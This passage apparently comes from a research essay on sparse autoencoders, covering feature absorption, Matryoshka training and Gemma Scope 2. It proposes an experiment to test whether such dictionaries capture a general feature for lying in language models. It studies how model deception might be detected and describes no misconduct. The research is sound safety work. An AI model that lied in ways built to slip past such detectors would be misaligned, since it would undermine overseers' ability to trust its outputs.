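None of these experiments tested deception, which Muhamed and colleagues mention only as a possible use. Experiments that changed the training data have covered refusal and harmful intent. Absorption is the failure most likely to affect a general concept like lying, but the methods designed to prevent it have been tested only on letters, topics and simple attributes.

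McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of change in *Gemma Scope 2*, a newer public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained the dictionaries with the Matryoshka objective, then fine-tuned those for the chat models on conversations in which Gemma had written the replies. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its announcement that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. The technical paper evaluates reconstruction, firing frequency and automatic labels, but not coverage of any list of concepts. It lists as open questions whether Matryoshka training resolves feature splitting and how much SAEs miss. Comparing the collection with the original *Gemma Scope* wouldn't answer these questions, because the language model changed too.

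A clearer experiment would train four dictionaries on one model, one for each combination of objective (ordinary or Matryoshka) and training text (with or without added examples of lying). Researchers could repeat each run with several seeds and measure recall as how often the best general latent fires on kinds of lie that the added text left out. If the dictionary misses lying because of absorption, the Matryoshka objective should raise recall even without the added text. If it misses lying because examples are rare, the added text should raise recall more than the change of objective. If neither helps but a probe detects all those lies, the model may not represent them with one shared feature, or the dictionary may be failing for another reason.
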